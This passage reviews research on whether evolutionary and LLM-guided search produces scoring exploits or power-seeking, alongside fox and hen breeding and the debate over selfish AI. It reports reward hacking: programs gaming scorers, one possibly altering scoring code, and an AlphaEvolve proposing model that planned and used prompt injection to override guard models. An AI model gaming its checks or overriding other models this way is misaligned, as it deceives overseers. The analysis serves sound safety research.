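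With the flaw removed, the search produced a working circuit. The best circuit of generation 220 still mostly copied its input, but by about generation 4,100 the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts. The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet disabling them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson suggested that they acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic effects on neighbouring parts.

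Thompson's final circuit did its intended task in an unexpected way. People often tell its story alongside the radio's, but the circuit is neither a scoring exploit nor an example of control-seeking. It was closely fitted to the conditions in which it evolved and worked perfectly only over a range of about 10°C. The best configuration's score fell by about 7% on another part of the same chip. Another member of the population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

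### The Lehman collection

Researchers used to pass on most such stories by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, whose contributors became co-authors. Although they chose the anecdotes for surprise, only 11 of the 27 headings concern flaws in a score or in the software. The other 16 concern valid but unexpected solutions or parallels with biology.

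In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks, scoring them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. He hoped for legs or snake-like movement but got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. When a uniform tower of height $h$ topples, its centre moves about $h/2$ sideways, so its average speed over the test is about $h/20$ per second. Doubling the height therefore doubles the score without any coordinated limb movement. Sims stopped this by letting the creatures settle before scoring began.

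Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. This produced a long pole with heavy blocks on top, which scored nearly ten times as well as earlier jumpers by falling head first and swinging its foot into the air instead of jumping.

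GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it and scoring each change by how many tests the software then passes. One test checked whether the output of a sorting program was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. Another test limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses almost none. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores even though they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and the test gave a perfect score when the answers were missing.

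The tic-tac-toe player came from a class competition at the University of Texas at Austin in 1997. Students' programs played a five-in-a-row version on an infinitely large board. One entry, an evolved neural network, encoded its moves in a way that let it choose squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include each new move. If an opponent stored every square, a move a million squares away in both directions would require a trillion squares. The opponents ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

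Not every story in the collection involves a flawed score. Researchers looking for ways to move a box to as many places on a table as possible disabled a robot arm's gripper so that its fingers would not open. They expected the arm to push the box clumsily, but their search found movements that struck the box in just the right way to force the fingers open around it.

In experiments by Mitri and colleagues, small robots scored points for finding food and avoiding poison, and each had a blue light. In some cases robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine their lights when they were near the poison. Others kept their lights on at the food but drove behind it, where rivals could not see the lights.

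The collection also describes *bloat*, which affects searches that evolve computer programs. The programs keep growing over the generations, mostly with code that does nothing, until testing them makes the search very slow.

| Design | Takes resources | Gains control over another system | Scoring exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | No | No | Yes |
| Thompson's chip | No | No | No |
| Falling creatures and towers | No | No | Yes |
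| Empty lists and sleeping programs | No | No | Yes |
| Program that deleted the answers | No | Disables the test | Yes |
| Tic-tac-toe player | Exhausts the opponent's memory without using it | Disables the opponent | Yes |
| Arm that forced its gripper open | No | Only over its own hand | Doubtful |
| Robots that signalled at poison | Possibly food | Misleads rivals | No |
| Bloated programs | Memory and processor time | No | No |

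### Which cases involve control

The deletion of GenProg's answer files is better described as an accident that broke the test than as an attack on it. Every program got full marks once the files were gone, so the program that deleted them gained an advantage, at most, over programs that GenProg had already tested. Selection therefore favoured deletion weakly, if at all. The deletion also depended on GenProg running its candidates with permission to delete the answers, much as Tierra's parasites depended on permission to run a neighbour's code.

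Selection favoured the tic-tac-toe player's distant moves because they won matches by crashing the opponents. This counts as a control-seeking outcome if disabling a system is a way of controlling it. The control was very limited, since the player could stop its opponent but could not make it do anything else. The network had learned nothing about computer memory. It received a board and returned a pair of coordinates. The idea of an attack comes from the observer, who knows why the moves caused crashes.

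The robots with blue lights are a clearer case. The experiment made them compete, so they benefited when their signals changed where other robots went. In the tic-tac-toe competition, a player also gained when its opponent lost. Sims's creatures had no such incentive, since tripping another creature would not have made them faster.

The arm that forced open its gripper recovered an ability that people had deliberately removed, which would be alarming in a more capable machine. The result also resembles instrumental convergence, because the search was collecting ways to put the box in many places, and a firm grip helps reach most of them. The grip is power in Carlsmith's broad sense of being useful for many aims, but the arm took nothing from anyone and gained no power over others.

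Bloat, the buildup of useless code in evolved programs, is the least dramatic of these cases but may best support a general tendency, because it can happen whatever the engineer is scoring. Suppose a program has 20 instructions, all of them working, and each mutation alters one instruction at random. Adding 180 useless instructions reduces the share of mutations that hit working code from all of them to one in ten. Most changes to working code are harmful, so the longer program leaves more undamaged offspring, although its own score is no higher.

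Bloat therefore shows that an optimizer can favour programs that resist change, and take up more of the engineer's computer memory as a result, without being an agent. Lehman and colleagues report a similar case, in which a search that could set its own mutation rate turned mutation off entirely. But the extra memory is a by-product, and a bloated program doesn't use it to accomplish anything. Resisting change also harms the search, which needs changes to improve.

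### Do exploits and power-seeking have the same cause?

Scoring exploits can reasonably be treated as evidence about power-seeking even where nobody loses control of anything. A genetic algorithm copies whatever scores well, whether or not the designer intended it. Falling over scored well, and Sims forgot to exclude it. If taking over the laboratory's computers had also scored well, he would probably have forgotten to exclude that too. Lehman and colleagues connect their stories with AI safety because the stories show how hard it is to foresee what a score will reward.

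Search can produce both designs that exploit flawed tests and designs that seek power, but that doesn't make the two equally likely. A search tends to find the high-scoring designs that are easiest to reach. Watson and Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting a well-known design that steers by comparing two light sensors. Many of their robots instead reached the light by spinning, which worked with a huge range of settings, while the textbook design needed a delicate balance between the wheels. The likelihood of power-seeking therefore depends on how many of the easily reached, high-scoring designs involve control.

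An exploit only has to change the few measurements that determine a design's score, which often takes less influence on the world than the real task would. Krcah's towers stood still, and GenProg's programs slept or returned nothing. In another experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were edible, but food and poison always alternated. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections, ignored the objects and reversed their last answer each time. Some simulated soft robots evolved to be only a few cells in size because the simulator ran small bodies in coarser time steps. They sank slightly into the ground between steps, and the software pushed them out again, which let them drift along without walking.

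A believer in the common cause could reply that these are the easiest loopholes to find. As engineers close them, a strong search might have to use more elaborate ones, and control could be among those that remain. The collection includes several cases in which closing one loophole led to another. After Krcah penalised towers, the search produced somersaulting poles. Ofria's organisms in Avida also found a way around his first improved test. When physicists corrected a model that had let a search place every carbon atom at the same point, the search found another violation of physics, and the physicists gave up. But Sims's creatures eventually evolved genuine ways of moving, and GenProg eventually produced repaired programs. None of these sequences led towards control of anything outside the test. The searches were also weak, so these cases can't rule out what Bostrom feared from much stronger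 ones.

The designers' choice of what to score can affect whether a search rewards influence. The reading group's notes compare a tool that searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips with one that searches for words that would cause many paperclips if the user read them. Only the second search rewards persuasion. If the tool scores a plan by what it would achieve when carried out, a dreadful-sounding plan can beat a persuasive one that makes fewer paperclips. The user might still miss a danger in the winning plan, but the search would not have selected the plan for hiding it.

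### How often it happens

These case reports show that a search without desires can produce a design that disables its opponent, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues go too far when they infer from the number and variety of their stories that surprising results are common. Their proposal to survey researchers to measure how often such results occur is sounder.

The collection makes surprises look more frequent than they are, because it includes a story only if a researcher noticed something odd, remembered it, submitted it and persuaded the editors that it was among the best. But Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers usually fix a flaw and publish only the final, successful experiment, so the scientific literature makes exploits look rarer than they are. Bird and Layzell's paper at least gives enough detail to show that no more than ten of its 20 runs produced a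 radio, though it doesn't give the exact number.

A collection of striking cases should have favoured examples of programs gaining control, since a program that attacks its opponent makes a better story than one that returns an empty list. The rarity of such examples in the collection is therefore some evidence that they were rare in these searches. But most of the candidates had little they could control. A creature made of simulated blocks can do almost nothing except push against simulated ground, so these cases are a poor guide to searches whose candidates can open files, run commands or reach other computers.

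## Evolutionary search that uses language models

In newer evolutionary searches, a language model writes the changes to ordinary computer programs. Some of these programs can open files, run commands or question other language models, so they are better suited to studying control-seeking outcomes than the older creatures and circuits. But as in the Core War experiment, the model's training on human text makes the results harder to interpret.

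### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known of these systems is AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind. A user gives it a description of a problem, a simple starting program and a function that scores any program. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and includes them in a prompt for a language model, which writes an altered version. AlphaEvolve then runs and scores the new program, and high-scoring programs become parents in later rounds. A genetic algorithm uses the same loop, but with random changes instead of a language model's edits.

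Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). It matched the best known answer on most and beat it on several. One problem was to mark as many points as possible on a 64-by-64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. An earlier computer search had reached 110 points, and AlphaEvolve found 112. For problems like this, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds.

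### Exploits that users found

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One source of loopholes was a check that only approximated the real condition. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the scorer tests it at only a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. Another source was cheap, unreliable language models used in the test.

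Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. They call exploits of the scorer "a frequent failure pattern", though they give no count. One evolved program defined its own kind of list and changed how its length was calculated. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the scoring function, but a scorer that measures a list uses whatever definition of length comes with the list, so the program could change the measurement without editing the scorer.

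Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two exploits in their own runs in more detail in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. While a language model reads a text, it stores numbers for every word or part of a word in a memory called the KV cache. For a long text, the cache can take up more memory than the model itself. The team evolved rules for which entries to discard, and scored each rule by how well a model then did on tests of long texts. In the final tests, a rule had to discard 88% of the cache.

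Two of four runs produced rules that discarded nothing and so scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with its whole cache. The last line of a rule was supposed to put the $k$ most important entries at the end of a list and return only those. An edit had deleted the characters that cut the list down to $k$, so the rule returned every entry, and the scorer did not check how many came back. When the team restored the missing characters, the two rules scored 68.2 and 27.0.

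The same exploit later displaced a real discovery. In a 1,500-step run, the search found a rule at step 1,073 that scored 90.7, close to the team's best. At step 1,264, a program with the same few characters missing scored 95.6, and the search did not keep the earlier rule. This time the edit was in a part of the file that comments marked as off limits, but the instructions to the model never mentioned those marks, and the software did not enforce them.

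### Evolved programs that tricked another model

In two small experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs call cheap language models. One was a game in which a program earned 1,000 units for identifying a hidden function. For 10 units, it could ask a simple question of an "oracle", a model that knew the function and was instructed never to reveal it completely. The oracle sometimes gave the formula away in its answer, for example by writing that it was easy to decide whether 1/(x+6) is periodic. Eventually the best programs were the ones that got the oracle to reveal the formula fastest. The team stopped this by restricting the oracle's answers to "yes" and "no".

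The other experiment was a logic puzzle. Three cheap models played guards in front of doors that hid $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third lied or told the truth depending on the question. A program could ask two yes/no questions before it opened a door, and its score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

AlphaEvolve soon produced a logically perfect strategy that should have won $110 every time. It averaged $83, because the cheap models could not reliably answer questions about what they would say if asked something else. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The proposing model then wrote that it would switch to *prompt injection*, text that overrides another model's instructions, and "attack the framework of the simulation itself". A later strategy earned $103 by telling the guard that a system error required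 it to answer truthfully. The last one earned the full $110 by announcing an override that suspended the guard's personality.

Opening one empty door instead of the best one lowers the average by about $3, so the differences of a dollar or two between some wordings may be luck. The whole rise from $83 to $110 is probably not luck, since it equals the effect of about nine empty doors.

This is a case of gaining control over another system, because the winning question made a model abandon its assigned role. But it is poor evidence about search without an agent, because the proposing model had worked out why the honest strategy was failing and written down a plan of attack before the search tested it.

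### How one exploit takes over a population

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) points out that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii, and the best known sum is about 2.636. Under the paper's settings, one program could become dominant quickly. The system divides its programs into five "islands" of at most five programs each. It takes 70% of parents from the top fifth of an island, which is one program when the island is full. After every 50 new programs, it copies the top scorers to neighbouring islands.

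Suppose a flaw in the test gives one program a score of 3. No program can score higher without exploiting a flaw, so this one becomes the parent of 70% of the island's new programs from then on. If its children inherit the flaw and a full island drops its lowest scorers, the program and four such children fill the island. That should take about six new programs, whereas the microbe with a 10% advantage needed 49 generations to pass half of its population. Some actual runs reached scores above ten billion, but a program with such a score spreads no faster than one with a score of 3, because the system chooses parents by rank.

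*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a takeover of this kind. The study analysed 600 evolutionary runs on five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput, and an exploit that scheduled only three of them scored about five times as well as the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

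They also checked how often a run's own best program had skipped the job or misreported its result:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling transactions | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Misstating the plan's own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
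| Packing circles | Nothing of the kind | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing of the kind | 0 of 120 |

The scorers for the last two tasks check that an answer is valid before scoring it. Poudel and colleagues adopted the same fix, and their scorer now rejects any rule that returns the wrong number of entries, however well it does otherwise. AlphaEvolve's interface has a model check the set-up for known weaknesses before a run. Bäuerle and colleagues found this useful, but exploits were still common during runs.

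Ishibashi and colleagues have a second model read each program after scoring and remove suspected exploits from the pool of parents. They report that this filter improved results with their stronger model, but their figures give little support for this. The best valid totals were 2.63110 and 2.63599 with the filter, and 2.63599 in both conditions without it. The unfiltered runs still found an excellent packing, possibly because they reached it before exploits dominated the pool.

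### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs for its users, while *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that modify their own code. Each agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read, edit and run code, and only the software changes. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it works and can still edit code.

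After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. People chose both benchmarks, and the agents could not change how the system selected parents. The gains seem to be real, because the agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, and a trick that exploited one benchmark would be unlikely to work on the other. But in a side experiment on reducing hallucinations, the system reportedly gamed the measure.

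Some of the evolved features use more computing, such as making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best one. This resembles instrumental convergence, since extra attempts help with almost any coding problem. But the agents used the extra computing for the assigned task, under strict time limits, and Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour. Two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

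### Whether selection or the proposing model causes exploits

The cache exploit didn't require intention. A random deletion could have removed the same few characters, much as a single wrong bit produced Tierra's first parasite, and selection then favored the change. In the guard puzzle, by contrast, the proposing model came up with the whole idea. Most exploits probably fall between these two.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit tests more often. Their filter flagged 7.8% and 16.6% of programs in the two conditions that used GPT-5.2-Codex, and none in the two that used a cheaper model, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The cheaper model wrote about 376 programs in those conditions, so at a rate of 7.8% the filter would have flagged about 29 of them.

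Their results also suggest that the model's access to project files and tests matters. They gave the stronger model the same task through OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve in which the model writes each change in a single reply. The model wrote about 1,500 programs per run and never got an impossible score. In their own system, the same model worked as an agent that could run tests and inspect files, and its starting project included the scoring code. It reached the scores above ten billion when the filter was removed. This evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only two runs per condition, all on one task.

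Oved and colleagues tested how much selection adds to what a model can do alone by comparing evolutionary search with asking GPT-5 mini for thousands of independent programs and keeping the best. An evolutionary step uses about six times as much text as an independent attempt, because the prompt includes earlier programs. With the same total amount of text, evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of 15 combinations of task and search method, including one where it did slightly worse. Its advantage was 23 to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible.

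On many tasks, then, most of the performance comes from the model and from picking the best of many attempts, and inheritance adds little. But the result depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on three of the tasks, evolution's average advantage over independent sampling was 30%. The comparison also stopped while the evolutionary runs were still improving, which favours independent sampling.

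This comparison measures good solutions and doesn't establish where exploits come from. That would require knowing how often the independent programs contain exploits, which Oved and colleagues don't report. If exploits were as common there as among the children of parents without exploits, the model would be producing them and selection would only be multiplying them. The 69 exploits at the top of one run are consistent with this explanation, and so is the absence of skipped transactions in the 118 winning Gemini schedules the team checked.

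*Evolution strategies* remove the proposing model from the loop. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to train language models directly. In each round, they made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scored the results. They then updated the original parameters $\theta$ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

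where $N$ is the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ is the noise in copy $n$, $Z_n$ is how far that copy scored above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The model moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt.

The researchers compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, the usual method, by using each to train a model to give short answers. The score depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. If that answer was "Red", any three characters would have scored just as well. Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which exploited this loophole. Models trained with evolution strategies never did this, although they achieved similar scores.

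The claim that evolution strategies game rewards less than reinforcement learning therefore holds in this experiment, but the experiment covered only one model and one task, with four runs per setting. Reinforcement learning also stopped producing nonsense once the researchers added a large enough penalty for drifting from the original model. Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution strategies favour parameter values whose neighbours also score well, which would rule out an exploit that works only at one exact set of values. They say they still need direct evidence for their broader explanation of why the two methods differ.

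Neither training method has goals, and the same loophole was available to both, but only one exploited it. So knowing that a search is running is not enough to predict even whether it will exploit a scoring loophole.

### How many exploits gained resources or control

These studies describe about a dozen kinds of exploit, most of which only improved the program's score. A program that schedules three transactions or redefines the length of a list has no more resources than one that solves the task as intended, and it influences nothing except its own result.

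The clearest exceptions are the oracle and the guards, where evolved programs got other models to act against their instructions. The cache rules are a borderline case of taking resources. They kept more than eight times the memory the 88% target allowed and scored well because of it, although no other program seems to have lost any. In all three cases, the task itself gave the program access to the memory or the other model.

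The impossible circle packings are harder to classify because Ishibashi and colleagues count these exploits but do not describe each one. Some of the agents may have altered the scoring code, which would have given them control over the test, something most of the other exploits did not achieve. None of the studies reports a program that took over the process that selected it or obtained computing power from outside its task. But Zhang and colleagues kept their agents in a sandbox, so the absence of such behavior in their study is weak evidence about what these agents would do with wider access.

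## Comparisons of breeding with natural selection

If selection itself made creatures selfish, breeding should do it too. Like wild animals, a breeder's animals differ from one another and pass their differences on to their offspring, but a person decides which of them reproduce. Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with breeders because of this likeness. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”*, argue that he meant the comparison as a generalisation from evidence and not just as a teaching aid. Breeding can therefore show what happens when the criterion for selection changes and the rest of the process stays much the same.

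### The Russian foxes

In 1959 the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a colour variant of the red fox, in Novosibirsk, Siberia. He wanted to know whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce other traits that domestic animals are said to share, such as floppy ears. His colleague Lyudmila Trut soon led the work (Dugatkin, 2018).

The breeders first excluded fearful and aggressive foxes and then selected for friendliness towards people, according to *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*. *Human Social Evolution* adds that most of the founders reacted to people with fear, aggression or both, but a few were calmer and explored the gloved hand researchers held out. Only about the tamest 10% of each generation became parents. Several generations later, most of the foxes sought people out.

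Belyaev and Trut also bred a line from the most aggressive foxes. *Fear and Foxes* reports that after more than 50 generations the tame and aggressive lines differ clearly in behaviour and genes. The tame foxes also have lower blood levels of ACTH, a hormone that triggers the release of stress hormones.

A standard formula in breeding explains why the response can be so fast:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents differ from the average of their generation, $h^2$ is the share of that difference that offspring inherit, and $R$ is how far the average moves in one generation. If tameness follows a bell curve, breeding from the tamest 10% makes $S$ about 1.75 standard deviations. If $h^2$ were 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the average would move by about half a standard deviation per generation. After four generations, a typical fox would be tamer than about 98% of the founders.

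The same formula applies to every trait. If a breeder picks the most aggressive foxes, $S$ is negative and the population becomes more aggressive.

The main doubt about the experiment concerns where the founders came from. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced them to eastern Canada. They were farm animals from a population bred in captivity for about 50 years, and *Being a Dog* says that farmers had already selected that population for docility. If so, the farmers had made little progress, since most of the founders still feared or attacked people. But the founders may have carried more of the variation that Belyaev needed than wild foxes would have, so a wild species may not respond as quickly.

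ScienceAlert reports that Lord and colleagues accept that Belyaev bred tamer foxes but doubt the "domestication syndrome", the idea that selecting for tameness reliably brings a set of other changes. Skull measurements give them some support. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found a larger difference between wild and farmed foxes than between the tame line and unselected farm foxes, although the samples were small. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published response, accepts the points about the foxes' origins but objects that Lord and colleagues used too strict a test of what counts as a domestication trait.

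For the question about selfishness, the best comparison is between the tame line and ordinary farm foxes, because both have captive ancestors. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison of 12 to 19 descendants of a line selected for more than 30 generations with 9 or 10 ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The selected foxes were less fearful, were readier to eat from a person's hand, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after someone caught and restrained them. Hybrids of the two groups fell in between, as we would expect if the difference is largely inherited.

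The foxes are therefore good evidence that selection can reduce aggression towards people as well as increase it. But the breeders selected foxes for how they treated people, not other foxes, so a tame fox may still compete for food as hard as any other.

### Muir's hens

Hens in shared cages often injure and kill each other by pecking, so a breeder of laying hens needs to care about how the birds treat one another. The difficulty is that a hen's egg count depends partly on her cage-mates. We can write the output of hen $i$ as

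$$P_i = d_i + \sum_{j\neq i} s_j,$$

where $d_i$ is her own contribution and $s_j$ is the effect that hen $j$ has on each of her cage-mates. In a cage of $n$ hens, hen $i$ changes the total by $d_i + (n-1)s_i$.

Suppose one hen in a cage of nine bullies the others. She gets more food and lays 10 extra eggs a year, but her bullying makes each of the other eight lay 5 fewer, so the cage's total falls by 30. A breeder will favour her when keeping the best layer from each cage, but not when keeping or rejecting whole cages.

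In an experiment begun in 1982 and reported in 1996, William Muir of Purdue University selected whole cages of hens. He housed the daughters of each cock together and selected or rejected them as a group. Between the second and fourth generations, the share of hens dying within a year fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens that lived alone and so could not be pecked. Average survival over the year rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237. Most of the extra eggs came from longer survival, since survival time roughly doubled while the daily rate of laying rose by only about 30%.

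This is a very large change for so few generations, and some of it may not be genetic. The unselected hens lived alone, so comparing the selected hens with them could not show whether conditions in the shared cages had become calmer, for example because of dimmer light.

The 1996 experiment compared the group-selected hens with unselected ones. Popular accounts, including a 2015 TED talk by the businesswoman Margaret Heffernan, add a second flock that was not part of the experiment, bred from the most productive individual hens. In these accounts, all but three of the "superchickens" had been pecked to death by the others after several generations. The high death rate in the experiment came early in the group-selected line itself, so selecting individuals within the experiment can't have caused it.

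Other studies provide better evidence for the idea behind the story. Muir and James Craig found that hens of a commercial strain, bred for high individual output, died far more often in shared cages than the group-selected hens did. But the two strains had different ancestors, so selection for output may not be the reason. In 2005, Muir published a fairer comparison using Japanese quail. Selecting birds for growth made them heavier only when he took their effect on pen-mates into account. When he ignored that effect, deaths tended to increase.

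A breeder who controls every mating and wants only eggs or meat can still produce animals that harm their neighbours. Selecting hens by each bird's separate output can produce bullies, which are a control-seeking outcome because they take food from others. Human control of breeding looks reassuring in the case of the foxes, but the hens show that the result also depends on what the breeder measures.

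### Where drives for dominance come from

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun apply the contrast between evolved and designed creatures to AI. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our history as primates. They see intelligence as an adaptation, like horns, that helps animals pursue goals but doesn't supply them. Animals' survival instinct came from natural selection. AI systems did not go through that process, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they can be intelligent without a survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

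Their own examples suggest that natural selection doesn't always produce a drive for dominance either. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest mate. Both sexes are intelligent and evolved by natural selection, but different things limit their reproduction.

The argument's weaker part is its claim that AI will serve the goals we set. Sims selected his simulated creatures for speed and got towers that fell over. Zador and LeCun also assume that AI development will stay free of natural selection, the assumption that later writers attacked.

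### Competition among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, agrees that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, but thinks it will act on AI systems. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions because they differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread more widely than others. Hendrycks therefore concludes that only the intensity of selection is in doubt. He argues that it will be high if AI systems are numerous and varied, if they change quickly, and if the companies and armies that use them compete hard.

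His main example is about the rules companies give their AI agents. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. Its owner gains an advantage, and other companies copy it. AI agents in general become less honest, though no one wanted that.

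People still choose the agents in this example, so it looks like breeding. In an appendix, Hendrycks rejects the distinction between artificial and natural selection as unhelpful. He argues that the people nominally in charge have little choice, because a company that picks the safer but less competitive system will lose to one that doesn't. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already proceeds by natural selection, because competition determines which systems people select.

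Muir's hens fit this argument quite well. A breeder paid for each hen's record has good reason to keep a bully, even if every breeder would prefer peaceful cages. But the quail show that the harm depends on the scoring rule, and that a rule that counts a bird's effect on its neighbours can reverse it.

### Two meanings of selfishness

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends anything. His example is a male lion that kills cubs fathered by another male. The mother is then ready to mate sooner, so the killer leaves more offspring, but he need not know anything about fathering cubs. We can call this *evolutionary selfishness*.

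*Motivational selfishness* is selfishness in the usual sense of caring about oneself and too little about others. Boudry and Friederich say that an AI would be selfish in this sense if one of its unconditional goals were to keep existing, whatever its designers wanted.

Behavior can be selfish in the evolutionary sense without being at all selfish in the ordinary sense. When breeders select for tameness, a fox that approaches people gently passes on its genes in place of a more fearful fox's. Its gentleness is selfish in the evolutionary sense, though nobody would call the fox selfish for it. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder sacrifices itself, but Hendrycks points out that it also protects relatives that carry the same genes.

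Hendrycks relies on the broad definition of selfishness to show that selfish AI systems are likely. That definition counts a system as selfish if it automates a job and leaves a person unemployed, even if the system doesn't know what a person is. It also counts a system that survives because it says "please don't turn me off!" and somebody feels sorry for it. This kind of behaviour is easy to expect from systems that spread.

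The worst dangers he describes require AI systems to plan against us, and evidence that they spread at our expense doesn't establish that they would. He warns that an intelligent AI pursuing selfish goals could anticipate and counteract our attempts to contain it, and says the problem becomes especially hazardous if AI systems intend to act selfishly. He also argues that people could lose control gradually because they depend too heavily on AI systems to switch them off, which doesn't require the systems to have motives.

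Hendrycks also acknowledges in the appendix that evolutionary selfishness doesn't entail seeking power or preserving oneself, since an agent may leave more copies by giving resources to its offspring. He notes that elephants evolved to be smaller and weaker in places without predators. Elsewhere he argues that power usually helps an AI spread, which is plausible but is a claim about particular environments.

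Boudry and Friederich use the same difference to argue that selfish replicators don't imply selfish individuals. Even if we describe a cocker spaniel's genes as manipulating breeders by building a dog with floppy ears and soft fur, we learn nothing about the dog's character. They think that talk of selfish genes is useful mainly when no intelligent agent is doing the selecting, and that when a breeder is, the breeder's preferences are the better explanation.

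This is a good answer to anyone who infers a desire for power from selection alone. It is a weaker answer to the gradual version of Hendrycks's argument, because a system can displace people without having a bad character.

### AI systems as domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution by natural selection as a matter of degree and places populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. One is how faithfully individuals copy their features, another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and a third is whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, so that a population can improve step by step.

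AI development differs greatly from textbook natural selection. Engineers make large planned changes instead of small random ones. Companies also borrow from each other, so a system inherits features from many sources instead of a single line of descent. The most important difference, in their view, is that intelligent people do the selecting.

Some departures from the textbook case do not make evolution safer. Borrowing genes or code, for example, may make the process less Darwinian but also faster. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect something similar of AI, because a language model could identify the functions it needs in order to replicate, then find code for them.

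Boudry and Friederich call AI systems domesticated, using the biologists' usual test of who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and copying itself. While people make these decisions, they can select for obedience as dog breeders have, and an AI that shows signs of seeking power should leave fewer successors.

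Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Some breeders select dogs for viciousness, and an army could do the same with weapons. In both cases, the danger comes from the criterion people chose, not from selection itself.

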